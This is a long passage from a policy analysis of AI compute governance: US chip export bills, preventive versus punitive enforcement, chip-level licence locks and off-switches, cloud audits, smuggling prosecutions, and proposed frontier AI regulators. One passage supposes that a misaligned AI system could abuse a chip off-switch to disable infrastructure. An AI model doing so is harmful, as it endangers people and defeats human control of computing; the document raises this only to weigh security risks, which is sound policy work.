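Congress is close to taking some of these decisions away from the executive branch, mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill it has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Jim Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate version in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, endorsed a group of chip bills for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures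 for Defense Bill* (2026)). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach three of them. As of 4 December the leaders had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
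| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, after giving allies 150 days to adopt matching controls |

The OVERWATCH Act would affect allocation most directly. A president could still approve H200s, subject to the 30-day window, but could not approve Blackwell chips until the ban expired. The MATCH Act probably matters more over the long term, because Huawei can't make many more chips without better machines. Negotiators have already softened it, so ASML could service restricted machines in China with American permission instead of being banned from doing so.

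*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require security measures on exported chips, compared with 180 days in the 2025 version. The department could meet the requirement with "periodic" audits alone, and Rehman, who is not a lawyer, points out that an owner who knows the date of an audit can move chips beforehand. Without waiting for the law, Nvidia said on 30 November that neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence tracking software, which had been optional.

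In July, Beijing denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tiahrt (2026) argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that the provisions would harm the American chip industry and that Congress should pass the defence bill without them. That argument is stronger against the MATCH Act than against the ban on Blackwell sales. Nvidia forecasts no revenue from China, whereas ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from there, and American toolmakers sell there too.

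## Preventing violations in advance or punishing them afterwards

Governments can try to prevent violations in advance, for example by requiring an export licence before a chip leaves the seller. They can also punish violations afterwards with fines or prison sentences, which officials hope will deter others. Lawyers call the first approach ex ante and the second ex post. A government worried about dangerous training runs could require developers to get permission before they start, or let them start without it and punish those who cause harm.

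### When the threat of a penalty is enough

Economists first studied this choice with accidents and pollution in mind. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared making people pay for the harm they cause with making them follow safety rules beforehand. He identified four considerations:

- **Knowledge.** If a company understands its risks better than the regulator does, it can choose better precautions than the regulator would, which favours liability.
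- **Ability to pay.** A company that could cause more harm than it is worth has too little reason to be careful, which favours rules.
- **The chance of escaping.** The same is true if victims may never trace the harm to the company.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts have work to do only when something goes wrong, whereas a regulator has to check everyone.

Shavell's list does not include irreversibility, which matters a great deal for AI. Payments after the fact can compensate for many losses, but they cannot remove a model from the computers of everyone who has downloaded it.

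Suppose a violation could cause $50 billion of harm, the firm responsible is worth $5 billion, and officials would catch it half the time. The firm can lose no more than everything it owns, so its expected penalty is at most:

0.5 × $5 billion = $2.5 billion

Suppose a violation has a 2% chance of causing $50 billion in harm, and the firm responsible has a 50% chance of being caught and can pay at most $5 billion. Society's expected loss is $1 billion, but the firm expects to pay only $50 million, a twentieth of that. The firm would therefore refuse to spend $200 million on a safety measure that removed the risk. Perfect detection would raise its expected payment only to $100 million, and a larger fine would make no difference because the firm could not pay it.

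Officials can do better by punishing the breach itself, whether or not harm follows. The firm would then risk up to $2.5 billion each time it broke the rule, so it would buy the safety measure. But courts rarely take everything a company has for a breach that hurt nobody, and a firm that expected the violation to win it a market worth $10 billion would still break the rule. Prison sentences help because an executive can go to prison however little the company is worth.

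### What prevention costs

Most of the cost of prevention falls on companies that would have done nothing wrong. Suppose developers start 100 large training runs a year, one of which is dangerous, and a regulator holds each run for 30 days while it decides. For a run on 37,000 H100s, the idle chips would cost:

37,000 chips × 720 hours × $3 ≈ $80 million

Holding all 100 runs would cost about $8 billion, which is worth paying only if the dangerous run has at least a 16% chance of causing the $50 billion harm and reviewers would recognise that run. The cost would be lower if developers could plan for the wait and use the chips for something else, and higher if reviews were slow. BIS took an average of 62 days to process an export licence application in 2025. If officials could identify the ten riskiest runs and hold only those, the cost would fall to $800 million and the break-even chance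 to 1.6%, provided the dangerous run was among the ten.

Penalties suit a late report or a miscounted training run, because the harm is small and the company knows its own figures best. Prevention suits a training run that might produce a model able to help someone build a biological weapon. Chip smuggling falls in between. A single diverted server does little damage, but the buyer named in the paperwork may be a shell company with no assets to seize.

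### Limits on the links between chips

Three of the four enforcement mechanisms that Sastry and colleagues describe rely on controls built into chips, and no AI chip on sale in December 2026 appears to have them. These controls are appealing because they stay with a chip even if it is smuggled past export controls. But they cannot distinguish good AI from bad, so each has to act on something that a chip can measure.

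The first would limit how many chips can exchange data at full speed. Each chip would have a fast connection to the others in a fixed group and a slow one to anything outside it. A group of 256 H100s running at 35% of peak speed could perform about 6.9 × 10²³ operations in 90 days, and would need about 36 years to reach 10²⁶. The chips would still be useful for smaller models and much scientific work, so a government could allow their sale to buyers it would otherwise refuse.

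Some of the engineering needed to limit communication between chips already exists. Nvidia's racks join 72 chips by links much faster than those between racks, and the company slowed the links on the chips it designed for China. It is harder to build a limit that the owner cannot remove. In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics cards that ran at about half speed when they detected cryptocurrency mining. Within weeks the company accidentally released software that lifted the limit on one model, and by mid-2022 miners could bypass the limit completely. Developers may also get around slow links by training in ways that need less communication between chips, as DeepSeek did to some extent. A limit tight enough to prevent this could also slow the serving of large models, which often run across dozens of chips.

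The security risk is smaller than for the other hardware measures because nobody can switch the chips off remotely. However, somebody must hold the keys that assign chips to groups, at least so that owners can replace broken chips. Anyone who stole those keys could build a large cluster.

### Chips that need a renewed licence

A chip could also slow down or stop unless the regulator keeps renewing its licence. In the version Sastry and colleagues describe, a small security processor on the chip stores the licence as a signed certificate, and the chipmaker runs the system on the regulator's behalf.

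Parts of this have commercial precedents. In 2023 Intel began selling server processors with features that customers could unlock by buying a licence. But nobody has shown that such a lock on an AI chip would survive an attack by an owner with a good laboratory. Nvidia has also publicly opposed "kill switches", and when it announced its Fleet Intelligence tracking software, it said the software could only read data from chips.

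The regulator would have to choose how long each licence lasts. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days, so a 90-day licence might expire after the run had ended. A one-week licence could let the regulator stop the run early, but every chip would need 52 renewals a year, and a renewal system that failed for a week would stop every licensed chip in the world. Licences that allowed a fixed number of operations would require fewer renewals for lightly used chips.

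Misuse of the off-switch is the most serious security risk among these measures. Sastry and colleagues warn that malicious people, or even a misaligned AI system, could use it to disable computing infrastructure, causing large financial losses and in some cases endangering lives. How easily they could do so depends on the design. If chips stop on command, an attacker needs to forge only one command. An attacker has to block renewals if chips instead stop when a licence runs out, which gives owners until the current licences expire to respond. With a stolen signing key, however, smugglers could renew their own licences indefinitely.

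Governments could misuse the switch too. A European hospital or a Gulf cloud company would need American approval every week to keep its machines running, and some buyers would choose Chinese chips to avoid that. If a government adopts the idea at all, it should limit the switch to chips in very large clusters and use licences that expire instead of a shutdown command. An independent body could hold emergency licences in case the regulator's system failed.

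### Approval by several parties

Under multiparty control, chips would not start a large training run until several parties, such as a regulator, an independent auditor and an international body, had signed it. Sastry and colleagues compare this to permissive action links, the locks that stop one person from using a nuclear weapon alone.

The mathematics of joint signatures is mature, and cryptocurrency firms use it to protect large sums. AI chips that run only signed work are much further off. Until they exist, a regulator could require joint approval, but the hardware would not enforce it.

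The voting rule affects both security and abuse of power. If all five parties must sign, an attacker has to steal five keys to approve a forbidden run, but can block every legitimate run by controlling a single party. Even a party that no attacker controls could use its veto to delay a competitor or extract a concession. If any three of the five signatures are enough, an attacker needs to control three parties either to approve a forbidden run or to block a legitimate one.

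Signatories would also need details of the run, which a spy could steal from the least careful signatory. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, might let a developer prove a run's size without showing its code, but this use is still a research problem. Signatories would also have to know that the chips ran the approved code.

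### Cloud access that depends on an audit

The fourth measure is the closest to ready. A cloud provider would rent a very large cluster only to customers who had passed a safety audit, and would cut them off if they later broke the rules. Heim and colleagues suggest providers could also refuse to run an unlicensed model, or disable an AI system that was spreading like a computer worm.

No law in force appears to require providers to suspend accounts on safety grounds. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required large providers to be able to shut down a customer's training promptly.

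Since a provider profits from granting access to compute, Sastry and colleagues want a regulator to set the conditions and the provider only to apply them. This arrangement would cover developers that rent their chips, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google is its own provider and would have to cut off its own access.

An intruder who took over a provider's account system, or forged an order from the regulator, could shut down a company and cut off everyone who depends on it. Mistakes can do the same. In May 2024 a configuration error at Google Cloud deleted the account of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, and more than half a million members could not see their savings online for about a week. A rule should therefore let a provider freeze a training run without deleting anything, and should treat the customer's public services separately.

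### From detection to penalty

After-the-fact enforcement starts when someone notices a violation. According to the *Annual Report to Congress* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency carried out 1,840 checks on buyers in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year. Investigators then collect shipping papers, messages and bank records. BIS can impose civil fines itself, while the Justice Department prosecutes deliberate violations. Either route can lead to a loss of access, for example through a denial order, which bars a company from dealing in US exports.

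Penalties in BIS cases, civil and criminal, rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. A few cases account for much of this. The $95 million fine on Cadence, which makes chip-design software, was 88% of the year's civil total. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking tools, agreed to pay $252 million for shipping $126 million of equipment to SMIC, China's leading foundry, which was blacklisted (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026)). Kharon, a research firm that tracks sanctions risk, found that SMIC was the customer in almost every BIS case in early 2026. The record fines therefore mostly punished sales that helped China make chips. Cases of smuggling finished AI chips have mainly gone to the criminal courts.

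| Case | Goods | Offence | Fine or charges | Gap after last known offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | Design software and hardware | 2015 to April 2021 | $95 million, July 2025 | Over 4 years |
| Applied Materials | $126 million of chipmaking tools | November 2020 to July 2022 | $252 million, February 2026 | About 3.5 years |
| Bosch | $72 million of goods and software for Huawei | 2020 to 2024 | $36 million, June 2026 | About 2 years |
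| Super Micro | $2.5 billion of AI servers bought, at least $510 million sent to China | From October 2023; last dated shipments May 2025 | Three people charged, March 2026 | 10 months |
| Houston | At least $160 million of Nvidia chips | October 2024 to May 2025 | Charges announced December 2025 | 7 months |
| Tampa | 400 Nvidia A100s | October 2024 to January 2025 | Charges announced November 2025 | 10 months |

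The gap for Applied Materials is based on the dates in the company's own announcement (Applied Materials, 2026), where it blamed a misunderstanding of the rules. The Bosch figures come from *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales* (Morales, 2026). Bosch had disclosed its violations and cooperated, and it paid half the value of the goods.

The largest case concerns servers made by Super Micro, an American company. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers as if for itself, and that a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. An eight-chip server costs roughly $300,000 to $500,000, so $2.5 billion of them would contain between 40,000 and 67,000 chips. 40,000 chips would be enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations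 in 90 days. It is unclear how many of the servers reached China.

The alleged fraud also got past inspections. Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers at the buyer's warehouse in August 2025, but prosecutors say they were empty replicas. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that a camera recorded the broker Willy Sun and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the day before a Commerce Department inspection. Sun then allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as a law firm's assistant. He pleaded guilty in October 2026 (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026), and a judge will sentence him in September 2027, nearly four years after the scheme began. Wally Liaw, a Super Micro co-founder, pleaded not guilty (Bloomberg, *Super Micro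 Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026), and the third defendant is still at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

Newer cases follow similar routes. *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) describes the October arrest of a man accused of sending $300 million of Nvidia servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. In August, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers had entered China. At eight chips per server, that would be about 590 chips.

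### Do the penalties deter?

The prosecuted cases probably cover a small share of the smuggling. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) adds up the American cases from November 2025 to October 2026, apparently counting only $510 million for Super Micro. At the server prices above, $974 million buys between 16,000 and 26,000 chips, while the Center for a New American Security's median estimate for 2024 alone was 140,000 smuggled chips. Counting all of the Super Micro purchases would triple the prosecuted figure, but the cases span more than one year. Catching half of all violators, as in the worked example, therefore looks optimistic.

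BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of the goods or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Peters (2026), who runs export enforcement at BIS, told Congress that this was not enough to deter offenders. If a smuggler's profit is 50% of the goods' value, a fine of twice the value outweighs it only when officials catch more than a quarter of offenders. If they catch 15%, the expected fine is 30% of the value, and smuggling is still profitable. Congress could raise the cap, but a shell company would not pay the larger fine either. The threat that matters to smugglers is prison, and conspiring to break the export law carries a maximum sentence of 20 years.

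For a large company, losing the right to export may matter more than a fine. Applied Materials had sales of about $28 billion in its 2025 financial year, so its $252 million penalty equalled about three days' revenue. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) notes that the company must also conduct two internal audits. BIS also imposed a three-year denial order, which it has suspended but could bring into force. Barring a major toolmaker from exporting would also hurt its customers and the American industry that BIS wants to protect, so the company may doubt that BIS would enforce the order.

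Deterrence also fails when a company does not know it is breaking a rule. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) warns that government training for exporters has slowed while fines have risen. Peters told Congress that his staff, whose budget was $87 million in the 2025 fiscal year, were "spread thin". Spending more on inspections and training would probably prevent more violations than raising the maximum fine.

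### Why neither works alone

Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using regulation and liability together is generally better than using either alone. In his model, regulators set imperfect rules because they know too little about the risks, and companies take too little care under liability alone because they might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Each approach makes up for some of the other's errors.

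Preventive rules create new opportunities for false reporting. The US rule of January 2026 on chip sales to China requires sellers to check their customers and guard against remote use (Baker McKenzie), but officials rely on sellers' own accounts for much of this. BIS made 54 checks on buyers before granting licences in its 2025 fiscal year and handled about 30,500 licence applications in the calendar year, or about one check for every 560 applications. The other 1,786 checks came after the goods had shipped. Locks inside chips would also need inspections, because an owner who can swap serial numbers might also tamper with a security processor.

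Punishment comes too late once a dangerous model is public. A developer could publish a model the day after training ends, whereas in the fastest case in the table, charges were announced seven months after the last known offence. A conviction might deter the next developer, but other people would already have copies of the model, and many could run it on hardware too small for any cloud rule to cover.

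### Combining licences, halts and incident reports

A regulator could use a different tool at each point in a training run:

1. **Before the run.** Only the riskiest runs need a licence, such as those above a high compute threshold or those that train on biological data. If the regulator does not decide within 14 days, the run may begin.
2. **During the run.** The regulator can order a halt of up to seven days if it has specific evidence, such as a failed safety test or cloud records that contradict the licence. A longer halt needs a judge's approval.
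3. **Before release.** The regulator can hold back a finished model while it checks an unresolved problem.
4. **Afterwards.** The developer reports serious incidents, and the regulator uses them to revise the list of runs that need a licence.

Halting selected runs costs much less than reviewing every run. A week's pause on 37,000 H100s costs about $19 million in idle chips. If the regulator paused five runs in a hundred, the pauses would cost about $93 million a year, against $8 billion for holding all hundred for a month. A mistaken pause also does limited damage, because developers regularly save copies of a half-trained model and can resume from the latest one. A hold on release leaves no chips idle, but it does not protect against theft of the model or accidents inside the company.

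For a rented cluster, the cloud provider could carry out the halt. Google and Meta own their data centres, so the regulator would have to order the company to stop, then confirm that it had by checking power readings or sending inspectors. A company that ignores an order should immediately lose cloud access or the right to buy more chips, since a fine might cost it less than the delay.

Current deadlines for reporting incidents are too slow for this purpose. California allows 15 days for most incidents, nearly half the length of a 33-day run. New York's 72-hour deadline would leave the regulator about 30 days of that run if the incident happened on the first day. A short initial notice within 24 hours, which the developer could correct later without penalty, would be more useful than a complete report after two weeks.

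Officials can halt only the runs they know about, and a licensing scheme gives some developers a reason to hide a run. The penalty for concealment should therefore be much heavier than the penalty for anything a developer admits. It should apply to the executives who authorised the run as well as the company.

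## Choosing who carries out each function

A regulator that licenses training runs and halts dangerous ones has to know about the runs, have the legal power to stop them, want to use that power, and employ people who can interpret a failed safety test. No organisation has all four in December 2026. An official can put the same questions to any candidate for any compute measure:

- Does it know what the job requires, or can it find out in time to act?
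- Can it lawfully demand an answer, refuse a sale or stop a run?
- Does it gain or lose by doing the job honestly?
- Does it have enough people with the right skills?

| Candidate | Information | Authority | Incentive | Staff | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export agencies | Licences and shipping papers, little after delivery | Strong over exports, none over training at home | Mixed, since trade ministries also promote sales | Thin | Refusing exports, fining sellers |
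| AI safety institutes | Whatever developers share | Almost none | Good | Skilled but few | Testing models |
| Intelligence services | Best on foreign projects | Can collect abroad, cannot fine | Reluctant to reveal sources | Large | Finding hidden clusters abroad |
| Chipmakers | Serial numbers and first buyers | Contracts only | Lose sales | Ample | Registering and locating chips |
| Cloud providers | Customers and chip-hours | Contracts only | Lose customers | Ample | Keeping records, carrying out halts |
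| Developers | Nearly everything about their own runs | Over their own staff | Lose time to competitors | Ample | Logging and reporting |
| Outside auditors | Whatever the company or the law opens to them | From a contract or statute | Depends on who pays | Few firms | Checking reports |
| US states | What developers file | Over developers doing business there, not exports | Mixed, since states want AI companies to stay | Very few | Reporting and audit duties |
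| Allied governments | Local data centres and customs records | Full at home | Mixed, since many want data centres | Varies | Inspecting sites, licensing machines |
| International bodies | What members declare | Only what a treaty grants | Fairly neutral | None for compute yet | Checking rival states |

Funding can fix a staff shortage within a year or two, and a statute can grant authority or require a company to hand over its records. Incentives are harder to change because they come from how an organisation gets its money. A single organisation doesn't have to meet every criterion, though. A cloud provider can keep the records while a regulator decides how to act on them.

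### Companies that lose money by acting

Suppose a cloud provider rents 37,000 H100s to a developer for 90 days:

37,000 chips × 2,160 hours × $3 ≈ $240 million

If the provider suspends the account over a doubtful identity check, it loses that revenue until it finds another customer. No law in force appears to require a suspension, so the provider loses nothing by leaving the account open. Companies sometimes disclose bad news voluntarily, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their encryption research, but officials can't design a system that depends on them doing so.

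Outside auditors are the usual remedy, but companies normally choose and pay their own auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit on airborne particles, but about 59% actually did. For roughly half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and re-measured some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

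Repeating an audit of an AI company is much harder than re-measuring a chimney's emissions, and there are so few frontier developers that assigning auditors at random would make little difference. Paying auditors from a common fund would still work, and so would having a second team repeat part of the audit.

### Agencies with more authority than staff

BIS has some of the strongest powers in the table but only about 500 staff. Congress gave it about $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, nearly a quarter more than the year before. Applied Materials alone agreed to pay more than that in February, $252 million, but fines go to the Treasury, so a record year of enforcement doesn't fund more inspectors. In 2025 a single BIS officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

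The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal AI testing body, is much smaller. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in the 2026 fiscal year, and it began the year with a few dozen staff. Britain's AI Security Institute had £66 million (about $88 million) for the financial year that ended in March 2026 and employs more than 100 technical staff, but it has no legal power to make a developer do anything.

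FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that a House draft of June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, but the sum is about the right size. Twenty evaluators at each of five developers, at an assumed $400,000 per evaluator including overheads, would cost $40 million a year. Recruiting them would be harder than paying for them, because most federal salaries are capped at around $200,000 and AI companies pay far more.

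The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensing private verifiers instead of funding CAISI to run the tests, because the tests don't exist yet. That is a weak reason to prefer private firms, which would have to invent the same tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation, points out that evaluations, audits and similar reports all depend on methods nobody has developed yet. It also suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent than private ones, since there are only about five leading developers. The stronger argument for private verifiers is that they can pay market salaries.

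The government also has conflicting incentives. BIS belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports, and the government's 25% share of Nvidia's H200 sales to China gives it a financial interest in approving them.

### Three bills in Congress

The three main frontier AI bills would each put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, but they differ on who would do the testing and who would make the decisions. The FRONTIER entries marked "July" come from the original bill, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised.

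| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside each company | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Safety standards | Government sets them | Regulator decides whether to approve a model | No binding federal standards |
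| Power to block | Commerce Secretary can stop a release or issue an emergency halt | No release without approval | Emergency orders lasting 45 or 90 days (July) |
| Limits on development | Bounds on growth in capabilities or on inputs | None | None outside an emergency (July) |

The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most work. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. According to Hashim and colleagues, evaluators would test models before internal use and before release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on inputs to development.

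Compute is the input auditors can most easily count, so this clause would turn a testing body into one that can allocate compute. CAISI would then need the kind of audited figures VCAD would supply. People skilled at testing models may also know little about job logs and chip conversion ratios.

Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost at once. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the main duties would start in mid-2028. If sales of computing power kept growing at the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year, chipmakers would by then be selling nearly four times as much each quarter as when the bill passed. Beyer says the sponsors are still seeking comments on the text.

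The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and wanted a law requiring them at every one. The bill would give a legal basis to something the government already does informally. The Center for American Progress recounts that OpenAI began the launch of GPT-5.6 with a few trusted partners at the government's request, and that Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad release. With a statute, developers would at least know who decides. But, like any hold on release, requiring approval would not guard against accidents inside the company.

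The FRONTIER Act leaves most of the work to private firms. Under the July text, which Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out, duties grow with a company's size:

1. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations publishes a transparency report and reports critical safety incidents.
2. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years also publishes a safety framework, registers with the regulator and undergoes an annual audit.
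3. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending also hires a licensed verifier, which can see unredacted material at any time.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then restrict the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a final one, and would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing.

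Breaches of most duties would cost up to $1 million per violation per day, and defying an emergency order up to $10 million. A large developer that failed to register for 90 days could owe $90 million, while New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million. The $90 million is still less than the $170 million needed in the earlier example of a company deciding whether to hide its compute.

The bill is weakest on the verifiers' independence. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that the top tier contains about five companies. A verifier that angered one of them would lose a fifth of its possible customers, and the other four would learn of the dispute. Under the July text, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether verifiers remain independent of the industry, but the companies would still pay the verifiers.

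Of the three, the SAFE draft gives testing to the people with the best incentives, but it is also the most vulnerable to a staff shortage. A sensible compromise would keep government evaluators in charge and let them hire private specialists, paid for by a levy on developers. Congress could also start with a much smaller measure, such as Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill, described in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The bill would only require developers to report dangerous activity to Commerce within seven days, and Commerce to tell congressional leaders about the worst cases within 48 hours. Even CAISI's current staff could probably handle this work.

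Any bill that has not become law by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again in the new Congress, which Democrats will control.

### Outside audits and the states

The White House's SI Force set a deadline of 31 December, so some developers will have outside auditors before Congress acts. Hiring auditors takes less time than the audits themselves. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks on site, so a single team working at that pace would need more than a year to assess five companies. A short deadline also favours auditing firms that developers already know.

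Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the Californian, New York and Illinois laws as sharing a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* says independent audits set the Illinois bill apart. California and New York can still learn from these audits, because developers large enough to be audited in Illinois will usually fall under those states' laws too.

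The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups had pressed for this in a September letter to the Senate, which also asked that government, not AI companies, set the binding standards. Leaving room for states is a useful safeguard while federal law is unsettled. A state can audit a safety framework, but only the federal government can stop an export or order chips at a defence supplier.

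### What supplier countries can block

American officials can subpoena a cloud company in Virginia, but for a data centre in Johor they depend on the Malaysian government or on the companies that supply its chips. The November 2026 rule on remote access therefore relies on the threat of losing chip deliveries.

Supplier countries have similar leverage, but it would take effect at different speeds. Taiwan could act fastest, by stopping TSMC from delivering finished chips, and in June 2025 it began requiring licences for exports to Huawei and SMIC. But a general halt would also cut off Nvidia's customers in the United States. The Netherlands can stop ASML from selling the machines that print the most advanced chips, and has refused since 2019 to license their export to China. It could also stop ASML's engineers from servicing older machines in Chinese factories, which would slowly reduce output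 there. Japan requires licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, and its companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals that chip factories use.

None of these governments can do anything about chips already in use, and each can weaken an American policy by declining to join it. If the United States barred its toolmakers from selling to China and Japan did not do the same, Tokyo Electron could take some of the orders. Allies also face retaliation, as the Netherlands did when China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant.

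### What an international body could add

Rival countries will not take each other's word, and each will suspect the other's inspectors of spying. An international body could inspect both sides under the same rules. It could also match chips leaving one country with chips arriving in another, hold one of the keys in a system of joint approval for training runs, and publish findings that countries outside the dispute would believe.

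A compute body could not force anyone to comply, so penalties would stay with the countries that control chips and machines. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, has the same limit. It reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, but the Council had to decide how to respond. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors at the end of 2002.

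Taiwan's status complicates giving any of these functions to an international body. Taiwan produces most of the world's advanced chips, but it is not a UN member, and China would object to its joining such a body as a state. The IAEA offers a precedent for working around this, as it has long inspected Taiwan's nuclear sites under an arrangement that also involves the United States.

China would have to declare its large data centres, including those running Huawei's chips, let outsiders check the declarations, and bind its own developers while they were behind American ones. The size of any limit would be the hardest point to settle. Epoch AI's figures put the United States at about 14 million H100-equivalents and China at about 2 million. If both capped capabilities research at 15% of their compute, the United States could use about 2.1 million for it and China 300,000. Beijing would have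 little reason to sign a deal that preserved the American lead, while Washington would refuse to give each country an equal number of chips because that would remove the lead. A deal would probably need something in between, perhaps with chip sales as part of the exchange.

China has accepted foreign inspections before. International inspectors regularly visit its commercial chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which China ratified in 1997 and which lets companies protect trade secrets. In July 2025 Beijing proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai, but a body for sharing technology would be very different from one that counts chips in Chinese data centres.

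Two countries can also start without a global body. Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency in 1991 in which each side's inspectors visit the other's nuclear plants. A smaller step would be for the United States and China to notify each other before very large training runs. China and Russia have notified each other of ballistic missile launches since 2009. Training runs are harder to see than launches, so each side would need power data or satellite images of the other's largest sites to tell whether the notices were complete.

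## How the functions depend on one another in real policies

A common claim in compute governance is that visibility has to come before allocation and enforcement. The need to check a rival's notices against independent data is one example. The claim is true when a government wants to act on particular companies. Prior visibility matters much less when a measure treats everyone alike, and some measures produce the necessary information themselves.

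### Where visibility has to come first

A cap on research compute most clearly depends on visibility, because auditors have to measure the compute it limits. Lifland argues that rules that never mention compute depend on visibility too. If developers had to wait three months before using a new model for their own research, an auditor would have to confirm that no internal job was running the model, that the company was not passing off its own research as customer use, and that it had no chips outside the audit. A company could also switch off required safeguards on chips that nobody knew about. Lifland exempts only measures as extreme as shutting off the chips. Even then, officials would need to know where the chips were, though not what they were doing.

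Denying chips to one buyer requires knowing who that buyer is and who owns it. Suppose 200 companies in a country buy AI chips and five of them send chips on to China. If officials know which five, they can refuse only those companies. Otherwise, they must either make all 200 apply for licences or let the five continue. Penalties require still more information, because officials must prove to a court that a particular company did a particular thing.

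### Where little information is enough

A limit on total chip production needs the least information about users, because inspectors at a small number of factories could check it without knowing who bought the chips. The inspectors would miss China's own production, but so would most other measures.

Subsidies also require little information at the start, because applicants describe themselves. Officials can misjudge the size of a programme without doing much damage, which helps because the British estimates of demand are hard to reconcile. Officials need more information once the compute is in use, to check whether it went to the work they paid for.

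### Access in return for reports

Companies will disclose a good deal to get something only the government can grant. Under a US programme of October 2024, data centres that met security standards in advance could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Export License Exception Expanded*). The January 2026 rule on chips for China requires exporters to list remote users, and the November 2026 rule lets American companies import chips into five countries without a licence if the exporters file reports.

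This kind of visibility covers only operators who apply for approval, which smugglers will not do. It still helps officials work out how many chips are missing. If customs records show that 100,000 chips entered a country and approved operators account for 85,000, inspectors know they have 15,000 left to find.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

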